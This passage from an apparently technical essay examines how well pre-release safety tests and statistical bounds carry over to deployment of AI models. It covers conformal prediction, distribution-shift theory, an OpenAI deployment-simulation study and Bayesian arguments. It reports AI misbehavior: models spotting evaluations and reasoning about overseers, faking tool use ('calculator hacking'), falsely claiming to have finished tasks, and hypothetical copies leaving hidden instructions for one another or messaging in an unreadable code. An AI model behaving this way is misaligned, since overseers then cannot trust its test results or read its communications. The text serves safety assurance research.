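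"Yes" is a reasonable answer to "My daughter is ten years old. Can I give her honey for her cough?" If "years" is changed to "months", the same answer is dangerous, because honey can cause botulism in babies. Suppose the successor never fails on the first prompt and fails half the time on the second, and the embedding model places the two prompts 0.05 apart. Then L is at least 0.5/0.05 = 10. If customers' requests move by only 0.01 on average, the bound adds at least 10 × 0.01, or 10 percentage points. Keeping the bound below 1% would require an L below 0.9, which this pair of prompts rules out.

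Angell and colleagues found such jumps in real models when they reworded harmful requests. A representation built around medical risk might put "months" and "years" far apart, but its designers would have to know in advance which words matter. The company can refute a proposed L by finding one pair that violates it, but no finite search can confirm that L holds for all pairs.

Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025) combine the two kinds of change in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*. Their model lets every item move a short distance and a small share of items move anywhere, including outside the support of P. They prove that, in the worst case, the two changes affect a conformal threshold separately. The share that moves anywhere is subtracted from the coverage, and the short moves shift the scores by a fixed amount.

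For the monitor, suppose up to 0.5% of harmful replies may change arbitrarily, while small wording changes move the suspicion scores of the rest by at most 2 points. To keep the miss rate at 1%, the company starts from the threshold for a 0.5% miss rate, the 995th of its 999 scores, and lowers it by 2 points. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies the same double correction to safe planning. This correction suits text better than the plain Wasserstein bound because the company can count rare jumps, like the one between "months" and "years", as part of the 0.5%, though it still has to know how rare they are.

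Aolaritei and colleagues tested the method on images from MNIST and ImageNet, with a coverage target of 90%. They added noise to the pixels and changed up to 5% of the labels. Ordinary conformal prediction lost more coverage as these changes grew, while the robust method stayed valid. But they knew the size of the shift because they had created it themselves. They also set the score's smoothness constant to 2 by hand, because estimating it from data gave a very loose bound.

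Their third test used a real shift, in photographs of wild animals from cameras in new positions. With well-chosen settings, the method reached 90% coverage with sets of about 7 of the 182 possible labels. But they found those settings by measuring coverage on the new photographs, which requires the correct labels. They leave estimating the settings to future work.

The model itself can also be trained to reduce the distance. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and Chen, 2025) combines such training with reweighting. Across six data sets, this reduced coverage gaps to 3.2 percentage points and produced prediction sets 37% smaller on average than those from a worst-case method. That gap is still more than three times the miss rate the monitor is allowed.

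### Measuring the shift with a classifier

Total variation covers every possible set of situations, including sets that no real model would single out. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) consider only the sets that matter for a chosen family of classifiers. They study classifiers trained on one source of data and used on another, such as a spam filter moved to a new user. The company's judge is in the same position if people checked it on the predecessor's replies and it now grades the successor's.

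Apart from sampling error, their bound is

error on new data ≤ error on old data + D/2 + λ.

The term D/2 is the largest change, from old to new data, in how often a pair of classifiers in the family disagrees. The company can estimate it without grading any replies, by training another classifier to tell old replies from new ones. This classifier has to come from a larger family, whose members each mark where two classifiers in the original family disagree. If the best one mislabels 45% of the old replies and 45% of the new, D/2 is 1 − 0.90 = 0.10. A judge that errs on 5% of old replies then errs on at most 15% plus λ of new ones.

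Sampling error adds another 20 percentage points to the formula's result at 95% confidence, for a very simple family of classifiers (VC dimension 10) and 100,000 ungraded replies from each source.

The last term, λ, is the lowest total error on the old and new data that any single classifier in the family can achieve. Calculating it requires correct labels for the new data, which the company doesn't have.

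Suppose a regulator lowers a recommended dose that a fifth of the replies quote, and the replies stay the same. D is then zero, but any classifier must be wrong about each reply that quotes the dose either before or after the change, so λ is at least 20%. No one can detect this from ungraded replies. Assuming a small λ is reasonable for spam, since users mostly agree on what spam is, but riskier for medical advice, where the right answer can change overnight.

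### Where the radius comes from

A worst-case bound is guaranteed only if the actual shift is no larger than the assumed radius. To choose the radius, the company could measure how much its traffic has shifted in the past. Two years of logs contain 23 changes from one month to the next. If these changes and the next one are exchangeable, the next is larger than all 23 with probability at most 1 in 24, by the same rank argument as in conformal prediction. The company can test this rule on its logs by checking how often a month's change exceeded all earlier ones.

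Replacing the model is a rarer kind of change. If the company has done it four times, there is a 1 in 5 chance that the fifth replacement will cause a larger shift than any of the first four. That assumes the fifth is like the others, but it might be the first to come with new tools.

Measuring past shifts is also difficult. Two samples of long conversations share almost no identical texts, even if they come from the same week, so a naive comparison puts their total variation distance near 1. Ben-David and colleagues note that this distance can't be estimated accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. Comparing the shares of a few topics is easy, but it misses every change within a topic, so it gives only a lower bound on the true distance, and the company needs an upper bound.

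Cauchois and colleagues instead look for variation within the existing test data. They examine many large subsets, each covering one region of the inputs, and choose a radius that gives enough coverage in nearly all of them. They reason that if coverage is adequate in every subset, it is also adequate for any future mixture of them. They call the method "still heuristic", since future data may not be such a mixture.

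They tested the robust method on new versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which other researchers had built by carefully repeating the original procedures. Even so, ordinary conformal prediction covered only 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images instead of 95%, and 80% of the new ImageNet images instead of 90%. The robust method covered more of both, with prediction sets that were not much larger.

Ungraded data from deployment can show that a radius is too small. Suppose the company trains a classifier to tell new prompts from old ones and tests it on held-out prompts. If the classifier marks 20% of new prompts and 12% of old ones as new, the total variation distance is at least 0.08, apart from sampling error, so a radius of 0.05 is too small. If the classifier finds no difference, a better one still might. The company also gets this data only after release, though it can limit the damage by releasing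 the successor to a few customers first.

Conditional shift, a change in outcomes for the same situations, also can't be detected from ungraded data. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) criticizes the method of Cauchois and colleagues for combining this shift and changes in the mix of situations into one radius, and proposes treating them separately. Separating them is sensible because the company can at least check its assumption about the mix against ungraded prompts. It needs graded prompts to check its assumption about outcomes, and with enough of those it could simply certify the successor again.

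That leaves judgment, which is easier to apply to total variation because its meaning is plain. A distance of 0.05 means that replacing one conversation in 20 would turn the test mix into the deployment mix. People who know which contracts the company has signed and which tools it will launch can argue about whether that number is too high or too low, but few people could do the same for a chi-squared divergence of 1.

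A company can judge carefully how much its customers will change and still miss a shift that the successor causes itself. Suppose the company tests the successor by replaying the predecessor's logs. In the billing example, the predecessor chose option A 50% of the time and the successor chooses it 60% of the time. After one such choice, the total variation distance between their conversations is 0.1. After 100 independent choices, it is nearly 0.7. A radius of 0.05 might therefore be right for customers' opening requests but far too small for long conversations. The company can remove this part of the shift by letting the successor write all its own replies during the test. The radius then only has to cover the difference between test customers and real ones.

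## How predicted rates held up when conditions changed

OpenAI tested new ChatGPT models on their predecessors' conversations to estimate how often the new models would misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares those estimates with the models' behavior after release.

The researchers picked user messages at random from the predecessor's conversations. For each one, they kept the conversation up to and including that message (the *prefix*) and had the successor write the next reply. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven were mainly disallowed content, such as hate or help with self-harm, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output or falsely claiming to have finished a task. After the release, GPT-5 Thinking also graded the successor's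 replies in real conversations.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It excluded business customers, programmers using the API, and conversations with attached files, so its rates describe only part of OpenAI's traffic.

Across three releases and 20 categories, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates how good the predictions were, because the rates varied widely (from about 2 to 320 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4) and common kinds of misbehavior tend to stay common. GPT-5.4's 20 actual rates had a correlation of 0.88 with the simulated rates and 0.87 with GPT-5.2's earlier rates. The simulation therefore needs to predict better than simply assuming that rates will stay the same.

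### Three registered hypotheses

Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses before they looked at GPT-5.4's real replies. They revised the simulation and its forecasts after the release, but before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes.

The researchers expected the simulation to predict rates better than the *previous-rate baseline*, which assumes that GPT-5.4 misbehaves at the same rate as GPT-5.2. The data did not support this. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score, which measures how probable the observed counts were under each forecast, was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

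Williams and colleagues also expected the simulation to forecast better than a baseline built from OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", sets of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For the baseline, they fitted a line relating earlier models' results on these prompts to those models' rates of misbehavior in use. The simulation did better in 6 of the 9 categories that have such prompts (p = 0.047). They don't treat this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes.

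The third hypothesis was that no new kind of misaligned behavior would occur in more than about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's replies. Consistent with this, an automated audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kinds. A behavior at that rate should appear about 20 times in such a sample, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. A union bound over up to ten new kinds gives 95% confidence. But the calculation assumes that the audit detects every new kind that appears at least 10 times, and the evidence for that is a single behavior, which the audit would have caught before GPT-5.1's release. Of the three results, only this one has the form of a PAC guarantee, and it comes from real use after the release, not from the simulation.

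The simulation looks better where rates changed a lot. Among the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was more accurate than the previous rate in 8. Over several releases, it correctly predicted the direction of such changes in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for Challenging Prompts. But nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much, and a baseline that predicts no change is bound to do badly on categories selected because they changed. In the other 9 categories, the previous rate was more accurate in 6. The simulation is still useful to a company that wants to know which problems are about to get worse, because the previous rate gives no information about that.

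### The largest miss

The worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall from GPT-5.2's 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies to 1.7, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the prediction.

A confidence bound would not have helped. Suppose the simulation covered 200,000 replies, about the number of conversations the study drew from GPT-5.2. A rate of 1.7 per 100,000 then means about three cases, and the 95% Clopper-Pearson limit is 3.9 per 100,000. The actual rate was nine times that limit. The limit accounts for sampling error, which was not the cause of the underestimate.

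To find the cause, Williams and colleagues ran the simulation again with prefixes from GPT-5.4's own conversations. This run differs from GPT-5.4's real replies only in the environment (the software that generates replies and the tools the model calls) and from the original simulation only in the prefixes, so the two comparisons separate the two sources of error. These errors can partly cancel, but in the worst categories the environment caused most of the error. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so for calculator hacking the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect that the cause was mainly a difference between the test software and the production software, which they have since fixed.

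Replaying the predecessor's replies caused only a modest shift between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, though in theory the shift could be very large. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns instead of one didn't noticeably improve the estimates. Ordinary changes in traffic may matter as much as the shift from replaying replies. In the typical category, the misbehavior rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI's changes to its instructions for the model may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues suggest taking prefixes from the most recent weeks.

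None of this makes the forecast a guarantee, which would require a limit, justified before the release, on how much the new environment and the new prefixes can change the rate. Williams and colleagues measured both effects afterward, for closely related models in the same product, and finding a factor of 2.5 there doesn't rule out a factor of 10 in a later release. They warn against reading their results as evidence of robustness to "step-changes in model affordances", such as new tools. They also note that a simulation of a million conversations will probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in ten million (the chance of missing it is about 90%).

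Tools make it harder to copy the environment, because a coding assistant may call them hundreds of times in one task. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a language model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code, records of past tool outputs and read-only access to the network. When a judge model compared a real run and an imitation side by side, it mistook the imitation for the real one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without this help. That is close to the 50% expected if the judge couldn't tell them apart, but both judge and imitator were GPT-5.4, and a better judge might spot the difference.

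Outsiders can't use OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues also tested predictions based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with older models in 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with OpenAI's logs to 2.44 with WildChat. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that 95% of the WildChat predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate (1.04 orders of magnitude). An outside auditor could use such estimates to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to certify that a failure rate is below 0.1%.

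### Tests that look like tests

A company that writes its own test prompts faces a much larger shift than one that replays old conversations. Williams and colleagues showed transcripts to GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. It classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from six groups of conventional tests as evaluations, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Its reasoning suggests it relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in solution.py.

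These signs are part of the situation, so a model with fixed weights can behave well when they are present and badly when they are absent. If nearly every test prompt has them and few customers' requests do, then P and Q differ, and adding more test prompts in the same style tightens only the bound on P.

These detection rates mean the total variation distance between test and use is at least 0.93, apart from sampling error, so a 0.1% failure rate in the test is compatible with a failure rate of about 93% in use. A developer who expects the test result to carry over has to assume that the model ignores the signs that distinguish the test from use.

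That assumption is often reasonable, since a model can recognize a test without acting on it. The monitors found no cases of GPT-5.2 mentioning the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning during ordinary coding and mathematics tests. In a set of tests for scheming, it did so 26.8% of the time, compared with 0.018% in real use. Nearly all of the cases in the scheming tests came from one test about sabotaging safety research, where the rate was 43.7%. In 8 of the 15 scheming tests, the rate was zero. The monitors also found *metagaming*, or reasoning about how the model's overseers will judge it, in 76% of transcripts from tests for cheating on tasks and in 0.12% of real conversations.

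The simulated conversations were much harder to tell from real ones. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. However, GPT-5.2 was continuing prefixes from its own conversations in this comparison. A successor that continues its predecessor's conversations might detect that the earlier replies differ in style from its own.

### The same model with different settings

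*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* measures how much reliability is lost when temperature or quantization changes, across 12 combinations of the two. In one test, the audit fixed deployment at a temperature of 0.5 and 4-bit quantization, then calibrated prediction sets under each combination with a coverage target of 90%.

On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark, coverage averaged 90.2% over eight models when calibration used the deployment settings. It averaged 63.9% when calibration used the other 11 combinations of settings, and 50.8% when it used the worst combination for each model.

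Changing a model's temperature after calibration can make its prediction sets miss correct answers. Suppose a model at temperature 1 gives three answers probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and calibration sets a threshold of 25% for keeping an answer. The set then contains the first two answers. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to 78%, 20% and 2%. The same threshold now keeps only the first answer, so if the second is correct, the set misses it. Calibrating at a low temperature and deploying at a high one can instead make the sets larger than necessary.

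The size of the effect was hard to predict. Average coverage on a benchmark of phone commands stayed within a few percentage points of the target. In sorting encyclopedia entries by topic, coverage under the worst mismatch was 89% for one model and 22% for another. A company therefore can't assume that a change of settings that was harmless for one model will be harmless for its successor.

If the company knows the settings it will use, it can calibrate under those. If it expects to switch between several, it can calibrate under each and always use the most cautious threshold. In the audit, this brought coverage back to the target in nearly every case, but made the answer sets larger. It protects only against settings that the company has listed and tested, so a later change, such as a new form of quantization to save memory, requires a new calibration.

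### A new mix of requests or new right answers

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, compared a change in the mix of requests with a change in what the correct answers were. Their model sorted customers' requests into 150 types, though some requests fitted none of them. A gate acted on the model's answer only when it seemed reliable enough, and otherwise abstained. The target for the gate's *precision*, the share of correct answers among those it acted on, was 90%.

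Such out-of-scope requests made up about 6% of the original data. When Priye and colleagues raised the share to 30%, the old gate's precision fell to 75.3%. Reweighting the calibration data with the true proportions of the new mix restored precision to 93.5%, but the gate then acted on only 45.5% of requests and abstained on the rest. With estimated proportions it acted on 68.7%, but precision was 86.7%, below the target, so restoring the guarantee required knowing the true proportions.

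Another test kept the requests the same but changed the right answers, so that some of the model's confident, correct answers became errors. Reweighting can't correct this kind of shift. When 5% of these answers became wrong, newly graded examples restored precision to 91.3%, and the gate acted on 51.7% of requests. At 10%, the gate never got a certificate and abstained on every request.

That refusal was appropriate, since a gate can hardly be right 90% of the time if a tenth of its most confident answers have become wrong. Even when a gate meets the target, showing that it does may take an impractical amount of data. Priye and colleagues calculate the amount for a gate that needs a separate certificate for each of 50 groups of requests. If the true error rate is 5%, each group needs 450 graded examples for an 80% chance of certification. If it is 9%, still within the 10% limit, each group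 needs 13,407.

A company also has to notice that the right answers have changed before it can collect new ones. Priye and colleagues tested a monitor that had 5% of traffic graded and checked for problems at 40 points. It detected a 2.5% shift of this kind within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

Rare failures take even longer to detect. Suppose the successor's failure rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, and people review 100 randomly chosen conversations a day. After 90 days they have read 9,000 and would expect to have found 18 failures instead of 9. If the company raises an alarm at 15 or more failures, it has about an 80% chance of noticing the change and a 4% chance of a false alarm. By then, at 10 million conversations a year, the assistant has produced about 2,500 additional failures. Checking every day instead of once would require a higher alarm threshold to keep the same false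 alarm rate.

### Auditing every batch

Power grid operators, for example, check in advance whether losing any single line would overload another. A full calculation for every possible outage takes too long to repeat after each change, so they score the outages with a fast approximation and skip the full calculation for those that look safe.

*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) used historical data to set the threshold for skipping verification of an outage, allowing at most 15% of the skipped outages to cause an overload. When the load increased, that share reached 50% to 86% on two of three simulated grids.

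The laws of physics hadn't changed, so the same outage in the same state of the grid would still have had the same effect. But the threshold used only the score, and a score that indicated safety on a lightly loaded grid no longer did so on a stressed one. A company that scores its replies can run into the same problem. When a monitor reduces each situation to one number, a change in the mix of situations can look like a conditional shift, meaning a change in how often a given score leads to a given outcome.

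Adjusting the threshold after each mistake, as in adaptive conformal inference, helped but did not keep the rate within 15%. On the largest grid, every outage in one group caused an overload, but the approximation predicted none for 97% of them, and no threshold on the score could separate those outages from the safe ones. Gibbs and Candès's proof for this method requires a setting at which errors are impossible, such as checking every outage, and a rule that always skips the outages with the safest scores has no such setting.

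For every operating decision, Manoharan's alternative draws a new random sample of outages and runs the full calculation on each sampled outage. It then uses fixed sequence testing to loosen the threshold while the Clopper-Pearson limit for the skipped outages stays below 15%. It also runs the full calculation on every outage that scores above the final threshold. If the score is useless, the method is slow but still safe, because it checks every outage.

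With 90% confidence for each decision, the overload rate among all outages below the threshold is at most 15%. Some of those outages were already checked as part of the sample, so the limit for the unchecked ones is slightly higher. In the experiments, at most 1.2% of the unchecked outages caused an overload, and the method avoided 29% to 75% of the full calculations.

A harder test replaced the grid's usual controller with one that minimized cost and ignored possible outages. The share of outages that would cause an overload rose from 30% to 61%. With the old threshold, 16.6% of the skipped outages were unsafe. Fresh audits kept that share at 4.3% but required running 84% of the full calculations instead of 54%.

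This guarantee holds under any shift because the sample comes from the same batch as the cases it covers, so P and Q are the same. Any particular skipped outage could still be dangerous. The guarantee also requires a reliable check that finishes before the decision takes effect. An engineer can calculate what an outage would do without causing one, but the company often can't tell whether a reply is harmful until somebody acts on it.

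Working in batches is also a problem for a chat service, because customers won't wait a day for an answer. The company handles about 27,000 conversations a day. To meet a limit of 0.1%, people would have to review about 3,000 of them, or 11%, and find no failures before any reply went out. The method would suit a model that drafts letters for posting overnight.

### Comparing the changes

The studies measure different things, so the sizes of their errors aren't directly comparable. They do show which kinds of change a developer can prevent and which it can only respond to:

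| What changed | Example | Error without correction | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situations | Prefixes from the predecessor's conversations | Rates off by a factor of up to about 2.5 | Recent prefixes, which may help |
| Situations | More out-of-scope requests | 75.3% precision, target 90% | Reweighting, if the new mix is known |
| Model settings | Different temperature or quantization | 63.9% average coverage, target 90% | Calibration under the settings in use |
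| Environment | Test software unlike the production software | Most of a 21-fold error for calculator hacking | A closer copy of the production system |
| Relation between score and failure | A power grid under heavier load | 50–86% unsafe, limit 15% | Fresh audits of each batch |

The developer controls the settings and much of the environment, so it can avoid those errors by testing the exact system it will release. Customers control the mix of situations, but the developer can observe that mix without grading anything. If the failure rate within a given situation changes, the developer has to grade new cases, and it needs a reason to start grading before customers report the failures.

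## What a guarantee can say about situations nobody anticipated

Suppose the company gives the successor a tool that no earlier model had. Many copies of the assistant run at once, each serving one customer, and the tool lets them message each other. One copy might ask another how it fixed a similar billing problem. Because the tool is new, it doesn't appear in the two years of logs or in the 3,000 test conversations the company built from them.

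All 3,000 replies passed. The company wants to know what this implies about the first day on which copies can message each other.

### Four kinds of surprise

A situation can be rare under P, as it would be if the company had tried the tool with a few customers. A large enough sample would then include the situation.

Some situations are also impossible under P, such as messages between copies in this example and photographs for the text-only assistant. The Good-Turing estimate leaves these out, because it covers only the unseen kinds of situation that P can produce.

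A new kind of failure can occur in a familiar situation. Every copy can already write notes in a customer's file. Suppose the successor starts adding instructions there for whichever copy opens the file next. The logs contain thousands of requests to update a file, but the grader checks only whether the notes are accurate, so it passes these replies. The bound on what the grader flags still holds, but it doesn't cover this harm. Once somebody thinks of the problem, the company can regrade the stored replies and compute a new bound without running new conversations.

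Finally, the standard can change. Suppose that over a year of using the tool, the copies have abbreviated their messages into a code that people can't read, and nobody minds. If a new law requires that staff be able to read every message, the same messages count as failures. Regrading stored messages works here too, but only after the company knows the new standard.

The impossible situation is the hardest of the four to deal with, because the company has no records of it to regrade and can't get any by drawing more samples from P.

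### Two models that pass the same tests

Let A be the set of situations in which the messaging tool is available, so that P(A) = 0. Imagine two models, either of which could be the successor. Outside A, both have the same response probabilities in every situation. Inside A, model G never fails and model B always fails. The argument has three premises:

1. The company computes its bound only from graded responses to situations drawn from P.
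2. G and B have the same response probabilities in every situation that P can produce.
3. The bound has to be valid for either model. With probability at least 95% over the test sample, it must be at least as high as the true misbehavior rate in deployment.

By the first two premises, the test results have the same distribution for both models, and so does any bound computed from them. If the deployment distribution Q lies entirely in A, B's misbehavior rate is 1, so by the third premise, a company that tests B must get a bound of 1 at least 95% of the time. Because the bound has the same distribution for both models, a company that tests G also gets a bound of 1 at least 95% of the time, even though G never misbehaves in A.

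This holds no matter how many test conversations there are. If the tool is available in only 5% of deployment conversations, the same reasoning shows that the bound must be at least 5%. A limit on total variation distance also adds 5% for such a tool, so the resulting worst-case bound can't be improved much without further assumptions.

The argument still works if A is merely very rare. The results for G and B can differ only if at least one of the n test situations falls in A, which by the union bound has probability at most n · P(A). A company that tests G therefore gets a bound of 1 with probability at least 95% − n · P(A). If one test conversation in 100,000 offers the tool and n is 3,000, that probability is at least 92%. The company would need about 300,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing the tool at least once.

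The proof that no monitor can guarantee coverage in every single situation has the same form. Barber and colleagues explain that without assuming smoothness, nobody can rule out a sudden jump at the one point that matters. The same argument applies to behavior that depends on whether testing has ended. Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves this formally in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, but stresses that tests remain informative about the conditions they cover.

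*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that safety research must give evidence that hazardous behavior is absent, even under conditions the evaluation didn't include. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, it treats a safety claim as a conjecture that has to survive severe tests, meaning tests that a false claim would probably fail. The 3,000 conversations severely test the claim that the successor fails in less than 1% of ordinary conversations, because a model that failed more often would almost certainly have been caught. They don't test whether the successor is safe with the messaging tool, because B would pass them as easily as G. A severe test of that has to let copies message each other, so somebody must first think of the possibility.

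To get a better bound, the company has to reject one of the premises. It can argue that B isn't a real possibility, or it can bring in evidence other than the test conversations.

### Real models generalize

B is an odd model because it behaves like G in every ordinary conversation but fails whenever the tool is available. Neural networks usually behave similarly in similar situations. In OpenAI's study of its own releases, for example, misbehavior rates changed by a factor of at most about 2.5 when the new model's conversations replaced the old model's.

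Generalization is a good reason to expect that the successor will do better than B. To turn that expectation into a guarantee, the company needs a number. Suppose that in the tested conversations nearest to those in A, a customer pastes in a message from another firm's chatbot, and an embedding model puts the two kinds of conversation 0.3 apart. If the chance of failure changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the successor never fails on pasted messages, it fails on at most 0.3 × L of messages from copies. To limit this to 0.1%, L can't exceed 0.0033. The two questions about giving honey to a child required an L of at least 10. With L at 10, 0.3 × L is more than 1, so the limit is 100%.

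Collecting more conversations from P doesn't solve this, because none of them will come from A. Barber and colleagues note that with a smooth distribution, a method can approach the right coverage in each situation by using smaller and smaller neighborhoods as the sample grows, but this only works where those neighborhoods contain data.

*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), which covers the theory of moving a classifier from one source of data to another, describes one common smoothness assumption as a limit on how quickly the classifier's answers change on the support of a distribution. An example in the survey shows how little this limit can imply outside that support. Evenly spaced points along a line alternate between old data, where the right answer is always 0, and new data, where it is always 1. The rule "always answer 0" is perfectly smooth and always right on the old data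 but always wrong on the new data, even though every new point lies next to an old one.

Few people would expect a language model to alternate like this, but the example shows why tests can't support the claim that failure rates change slowly between the tested situations and A. Tests can support that claim only for changes among the tested situations.

### Limiting what the model could be

The company could also try to rule out B by restricting the class of possible models. A trained network is not an arbitrary function, and statistical guarantees are often much stronger when the class is simple.

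Suppose the company knows that the successor never fails when the number of copies in a conversation is at or below some cutoff, and always fails above it. This class of models is about as simple as possible, since one number describes each model. But every tested conversation involved exactly one copy, so the tests are equally compatible with a cutoff of one and a cutoff of a million.

The survey presents a theorem that generalizes this example. A learning program receives labeled examples from an old source and unlabeled examples from a new one, and must produce a classifier for the new source. The theorem assumes that each input has the same right answer in both sources and that some simple rule in the chosen class, such as a cutoff, does well on both. Even so, for some pairs of sources, whatever the learning program and however many examples it receives, some choice of right answers makes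 it wrong on at least half of the new data with probability at least one half.

The theorem is about learning a classifier, while the company only wants to certify a model it already has. But the company faces the same obstacle, because the old data don't determine the correct answers on the new data.

A restriction helps if it links behavior inside A to behavior outside it. Suppose the successor's chance of failure depended only on a message's content, not on who sent it. If the copies also sent each other the same sorts of messages as customers send, the 3,000 tests would cover those messages too. But the company would need evidence for this, perhaps from tests that vary the sender. If the successor follows instructions from copies more readily than those from customers, the restriction is false and the guarantee no longer holds.

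### Making the bad model improbable

A Bayesian would accept that B is possible but assign it a low probability. Suppose the company starts with the beliefs in the middle column and then sees 3,000 clean conversations:

| Type of successor | Probability before testing | Probability after 3,000 clean conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Never fails | 89.9% | 99.89% |
| Fails in 1% of ordinary conversations and always with the tool | 10% | Practically zero |
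| Fails only with the tool (model B) | 0.1% | 0.11% |

The probability that the successor is a model that fails with the tool drops from 10.1% to 0.11%, so the company can learn a lot about A from ordinary tests. But the tests only rule out models that also fail in ordinary conversations. The model that never fails was 899 times as probable as B before the tests, and it still is afterward. Another 3 million clean conversations wouldn't change that ratio. The remaining 0.11% comes almost entirely from the 0.1% probability that the company assumed for B at the start.

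Engineers who assess safety-critical software have a partial solution called conservative Bayesian inference. As *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes it, the assessor states a few beliefs, considers every prior that fits them, and reports the worst result. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) model failures as independent events with a fixed but unknown rate and derive worst-case probabilities that software will keep running without failure.

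Suppose the company is 90% sure that the successor fails on at most 0.1% of its messages to copies, and assumes nothing else. The worst prior puts the other 10% on a model that always fails, so the probability that the first message fails could be as high as 10.1%. Ordinary conversations can't lower this figure, because the company hasn't assumed any link between ordinary failures and failures with the tool. If 100 messages go well in a trial of the tool, the worst-case probability that the next one fails drops to 0.14%. A small trial inside A therefore lowers the worst-case probability more than any number of tests outside it, but the company can run one only if it knows about A.

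In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to justify a prior against bad models instead of assuming one. They propose an AI system that only makes predictions. It learns to approximate the Bayesian posterior given a fixed set of data, and its training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. The predictor could then serve as a guardrail by estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm.

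They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind this guardrail would make a specified harm too likely. Their main theorem states that

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Bengio and colleagues group randomly initialized predictors by training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. They argue that R is tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors, which random initialization would almost never produce. They argue that C is small because nothing in the training favors those errors.

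This answers the two-model argument better than assuming 0.1% does, because it gives a reason why B should be improbable. The weak point is C, because training could accidentally favor dangerous predictors, and the theorem assumes a limit on how much.

Bengio and colleagues also state that their guarantee is relative to the posterior, which can differ from the truth. If the data contain little about assistants that message each other, the posterior may assign a low probability of harm to a harmful message. A predictor that matches the posterior perfectly would then let the message through, and the theorem would still hold. They leave open whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards and whether the guarantee holds when several predictors interact. The theorem excludes training that rewards replies people like, which is common for chat assistants, so it doesn't cover the company's successor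 if the successor was trained that way.

### Earlier releases as evidence

The company can also reject the first premise, because it has evidence besides conversations from P. Some of its past model releases led to situations that no earlier log contained. If those releases all went well, that seems to be a reason to expect the next one to go well too.

Call a release clean if its misbehavior rate stays below 0.1% in its first month, and failed otherwise. Suppose the company makes k + 1 releases whose labels (clean or failed) are exchangeable. For k clean releases to come first and a failure last, exactly one of the k + 1 must fail, and it must be the last one. If exactly one fails, it is equally likely to be in any position, so the probability that it comes last is 1/(k + 1). Therefore

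Pr(k clean releases, then a failure) = Pr(exactly one failure) / (k + 1) ≤ 1/(k + 1).

With k = 10, the limit is 1/11, or 9.1%. A limit of 5% requires 19 earlier releases, and a limit of 0.1% requires 999.

The 9.1% is an upper limit on the chance, judged before any release, that ten releases go well and the eleventh fails. Once ten have gone well, the probability that the eleventh fails can be much higher. Suppose it was certain from the start that exactly one of eleven releases would fail, with each equally likely to be the one. There was a 1 in 11 chance that the first ten would go well, but once they have, the eleventh is sure to fail. To get a probability for the next release, the company needs a prior. If it considers every long-run failure rate equally likely beforehand, the probability is 1/(k + 2) after k clean releases, or 8.3% after ten.

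*Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) develops conformal methods for data from several environments, such as different electrodes that measure brain chemicals. The methods assume that the environments are exchangeable, although individual observations from different environments need not be.

The company could apply this to its monitor for harmful replies by treating each release as an environment. For each of the ten earlier releases, it finds the threshold that would have caught 99% of that release's harmful replies, and it uses the strictest of the ten. With probability at least 10/11, the monitor will catch at least 99% of the next release's harmful replies. If the company wants 95% confidence from ten releases, the monitor has to flag everything. Duchi and colleagues found that these methods can be overcautious, and that a small amount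 of data from the new environment makes their prediction sets smaller.

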